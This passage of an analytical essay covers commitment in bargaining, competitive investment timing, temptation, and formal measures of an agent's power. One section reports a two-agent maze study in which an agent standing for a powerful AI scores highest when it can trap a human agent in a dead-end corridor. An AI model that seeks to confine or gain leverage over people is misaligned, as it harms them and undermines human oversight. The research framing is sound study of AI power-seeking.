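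Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a buyer could give up an option that he is still physically able to take. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would have gained him $1,000, but with the bet he would lose $4,000. The seller can see that he would refuse to pay more than $16,000, so she accepts that price. Strict instructions to an agent can serve the same purpose. If a board authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the seller has nobody she can persuade to raise the limit in the meantime.

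The commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse. Schelling points out that the seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would do well to take it, since the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The seller might also commit first.

If both sides can commit, they may both end up worse off. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter, so that each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. Suppose the car's buyer and seller would normally settle on $7,000 and gain $3,000 each. Either can instead commit to a preferred price, $5,000 for the buyer or $9,000 for the seller. If only one commits, that side gains $5,000 and the other gains $1,000. If both commit, there is no sale. When neither has reason to expect the other to give way, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 2/3. The sale then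 fails four times in nine, and each side gains $1,667 on average, which is less than if neither could commit.

Information can hurt an agent for the same reason. An agent acting alone can ignore news it doesn't want, but Schelling notes that a bargainer who can't receive messages may have an advantage, because the other side can't deter him with a commitment he doesn't know about.

### Waiting when a rival can act first

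Pindyck's firm could wait a year to learn the price of widgets because nobody else could build the factory. Smit and Trigeorgis, in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, show what happens when someone else can. A plant costs $80 million and is worth $100 million today, so building it now gains $20 million. Next year it will be worth either $180 million or $60 million. The right to wait and see is worth $37 million to a firm with an exclusive licence. (They price it as a trader would, using the 40 percent chance of the higher value that the plant's current value implies at 8 percent interest.)

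If two firms share the opportunity, a firm that builds alone takes the whole $20 million. Otherwise, they split whatever amount is available. The table lists each firm's gain in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 18.5, 18.5 | 0, 20 |
| A builds now | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

Building now is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both build and gain $10 million. Both still have the right to wait, but it has become worthless. They would each gain $8.5 million if a regulator banned building this year. Unlike the car buyer, neither firm would gain if it alone committed to waiting, because its rival would then build and leave it with nothing.

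More uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile again. If the plant will be worth either $200 million or $40 million, waiting is worth $47 million by the same method. Half of that is more than $20 million, so a firm should wait if it expects its rival to wait, but it should still build if it expects its rival to build.

In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) let the firms act at any moment. Two identical firms can each pay 100 to enter a new market. Demand, Y, grows by 1.5 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm earns 0.75Y a year while it is alone in the market and 0.5Y once both are in.

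The firm that enters second faces no further rivals, so it can use a rule like McDonald and Siegel's for the canal. It waits until its future income is worth about 1.76 times the cost of entering, which happens when Y reaches 12.32. By the same rule, a firm with an exclusive right to the market would enter when Y reaches 8.21.

Neither firm can safely wait until Y reaches 8.21. If one planned to, the other could enter slightly sooner and have the market to itself until Y reached 12.32. The first firm would then want to enter sooner still, and so on. This stops at Y = 6.26, where entering first is worth no more than entering second. Each firm's position is then worth about 16 under the model's formulas, while an exclusive right would be worth about 41. Racing to enter first therefore loses more than a fifth of the opportunity's total value, and the firms split the rest.

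A market that opens when Y is already 8 is riskier. Entering first is worth 39, entering second 28, and entering together only 14. Each firm enters with probability 0.45, and they repeat this until at least one has entered. They enter together 28 percent of the time.

A firm can benefit from being a weaker competitor. In a related model, both firms already sell an older product and can pay to upgrade it. Huisman and colleagues find a range of costs in which a firm becomes more valuable as its own upgrade gets more expensive, because its rival has less reason to hurry and the firm keeps its existing profits for longer.

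Competition doesn't always destroy the value of waiting. Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, studies two firms that can expand a little at a time and respond to each other's size. If they use the simplest strategies, they invest as soon as they break even, and waiting is worth nothing. But when their strategies are more responsive, each firm knows that expanding early would make its rival expand too, so both hold back and keep some of the option's value. Many earlier models don't show this effect because their firms commit to an investment plan and never react. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) finds that firms also delay entry significantly when the second to enter has lower costs.

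### Two agents in a maze

The best an agent can do may depend on what another agent does, so POWER needs a new definition when there are two. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, train the agents in turn. The one that represents a human, H, learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the other agent moves at random. The researchers then freeze H's policies and train the second agent, A, which represents a powerful AI, to do as well as it can against them. They assume that an AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still. A's POWER is

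$$\text{POWER}_A(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V_A^{\pi_A}(s\mid\pi_H)-R_A(s)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ is H's frozen policy, $\pi_A$ is A's best response to it, and the average covers both agents' possible goals. H's POWER has the same form, but H keeps its frozen policy. It therefore measures how well H's old habits work once A is there, which may be less than the best H could do.

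Harris and simonsdsuo placed the agents in a maze of 31 cells and gave them unrelated goals. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell. For each version, they calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
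|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When short-sighted agents can't share a cell, standing side by side restricts them both. This gives them a common interest in keeping apart, which slightly reduces the conflict between them. Far-sighted agents conflict more, because A can trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER is highest when H is in that corridor and A is two steps away from being able to block the exit. This effect appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor γ rose above 0.9.

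To keep H trapped, A would have to stay near the exit and give up most of its own freedom to move. But its POWER peaks earlier, while it can still choose whether to block the exit. The maze therefore shows that the ability to confine someone is a valuable option. Unlike the car buyer example, it doesn't show an agent gaining power by giving up options.

Some of the conflict also comes from how the researchers assigned rewards. Each agent had a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so a cell might give H a high reward only while A was in a particular other cell. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could share cells, neither would affect the other, and the correlation would be exactly zero. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as examples, not a systematic study, and say that early tests gave noticeably different results when A's initial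 behaviour wasn't random.

### Power that everyone can have

In an earlier experiment on a smaller grid, Harris and simonsdsuo gave the two agents identical goals and found no conflict between them. Tarsney describes a case in which everyone has absolute power without any conflict. The members of a group ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so deferential that if anyone suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each person could therefore get any pizza with certainty. Tarsney concludes that power isn't inherently rivalrous, but that it must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer.

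The example works only if no two people use their power at once. Suppose two friends are choosing between two pizzas, and each friend's enjoyment of each pizza is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If each would defer to the other, each has a POWER of 2/3, like the agent in the hall. But they can't both average that much. If one friend decides, the other averages 1/2. Even if they always order the pizza with the higher total enjoyment, they average only 0.62 each. If their tastes always matched, both would average 2/3.

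We can't add up several agents' POWER to find out what they could achieve together. An agent's power also depends on people's willingness to defer to it, so it could lose power without any change in its abilities.

### Temptation

An unwanted option can hurt someone even when nobody else is involved. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a woman who decides in the morning that she wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. They value a menu M as

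$$U(M)=\max_{x\in M}\left[u(x)+v(x)\right]-\max_{y\in M}v(y),$$

where u is how good a dish is for her when it is the only one on the menu, and v is how tempting it is. She chooses the dish with the highest u + v. If she resists the most tempting dish, the difference in v is the cost of her self-control.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 5 and a v of 0, while the hamburger has a u of 2 and a v of either 2 or 4.

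| Menu | Value if the hamburger's v is 2 | Value if the hamburger's v is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 3 (she resists) | 2 (she gives in) |
| Hamburger only | 2 | 2 |

In the middle column, she eats the same lunch from either menu, but she is worse off by 2 with the longer menu than with the vegetarian one because resisting takes effort.

Earlier economists explained such cases by supposing that a person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime. On this account, her morning self restricts her later self, much as the car buyer restricts himself to influence the seller. Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same cases with a diner whose preferences stay the same throughout. Consistent preferences therefore don't guarantee that extra options are harmless. The options she doesn't use must also have no effect on her.

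Gul and Pesendorfer's formula requires the value of two menus combined to lie between the values of the separate menus. They acknowledge that this could fail, for instance if temptations build up, so that a menu with both hamburgers and cake is worse than a menu with either one alone. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini criticize the condition for excluding some kinds of temptation.

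### Valuing options after others respond

If "options" means the moves a person could make, the car buyer and the diner show that more options don't always give more power. Power can still be an option value if we instead list the outcomes a person can actually reach. After the seller has responded, the free buyer can have the car for $9,000 or go without, and the bound buyer can have it for $5,000 or go without. Valuing each menu by its best item correctly ranks the bound buyer higher. Similarly, a vegetarian lunch with a hamburger within reach is a different outcome from the same lunch without one, so the longer menu doesn't include everything the shorter one offers.

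This defence of the option-value account is reasonable, but accepting it means losing one of the account's most reliable results. Removing a door never increases the hall's POWER, whatever the goal distribution, so an evaluator can rank some positions without knowing anything about an agent's goals. But once other people respond, removing a move can increase what an agent attains, so the evaluator has to predict their responses before ranking even these positions.

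It may not be possible to predict a single outcome. When the car's buyer and seller bargain by letter, three outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own plan. If the buyer commits and the seller gives way, the buyer gains $5,000. If the seller commits and the buyer gives way, the buyer gains $1,000. If both decide at random whether to commit, the buyer gains $1,667 on average. His goal and his possible moves are the same in all three cases.

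Harris and simonsdsuo avoid this problem by freezing the human's policy, which gives each position a single value. But their human learned that policy alongside an AI that moved at random, so it had no reason to treat anything the AI did as a commitment. Their version of POWER therefore can't measure what an agent would gain by binding itself.
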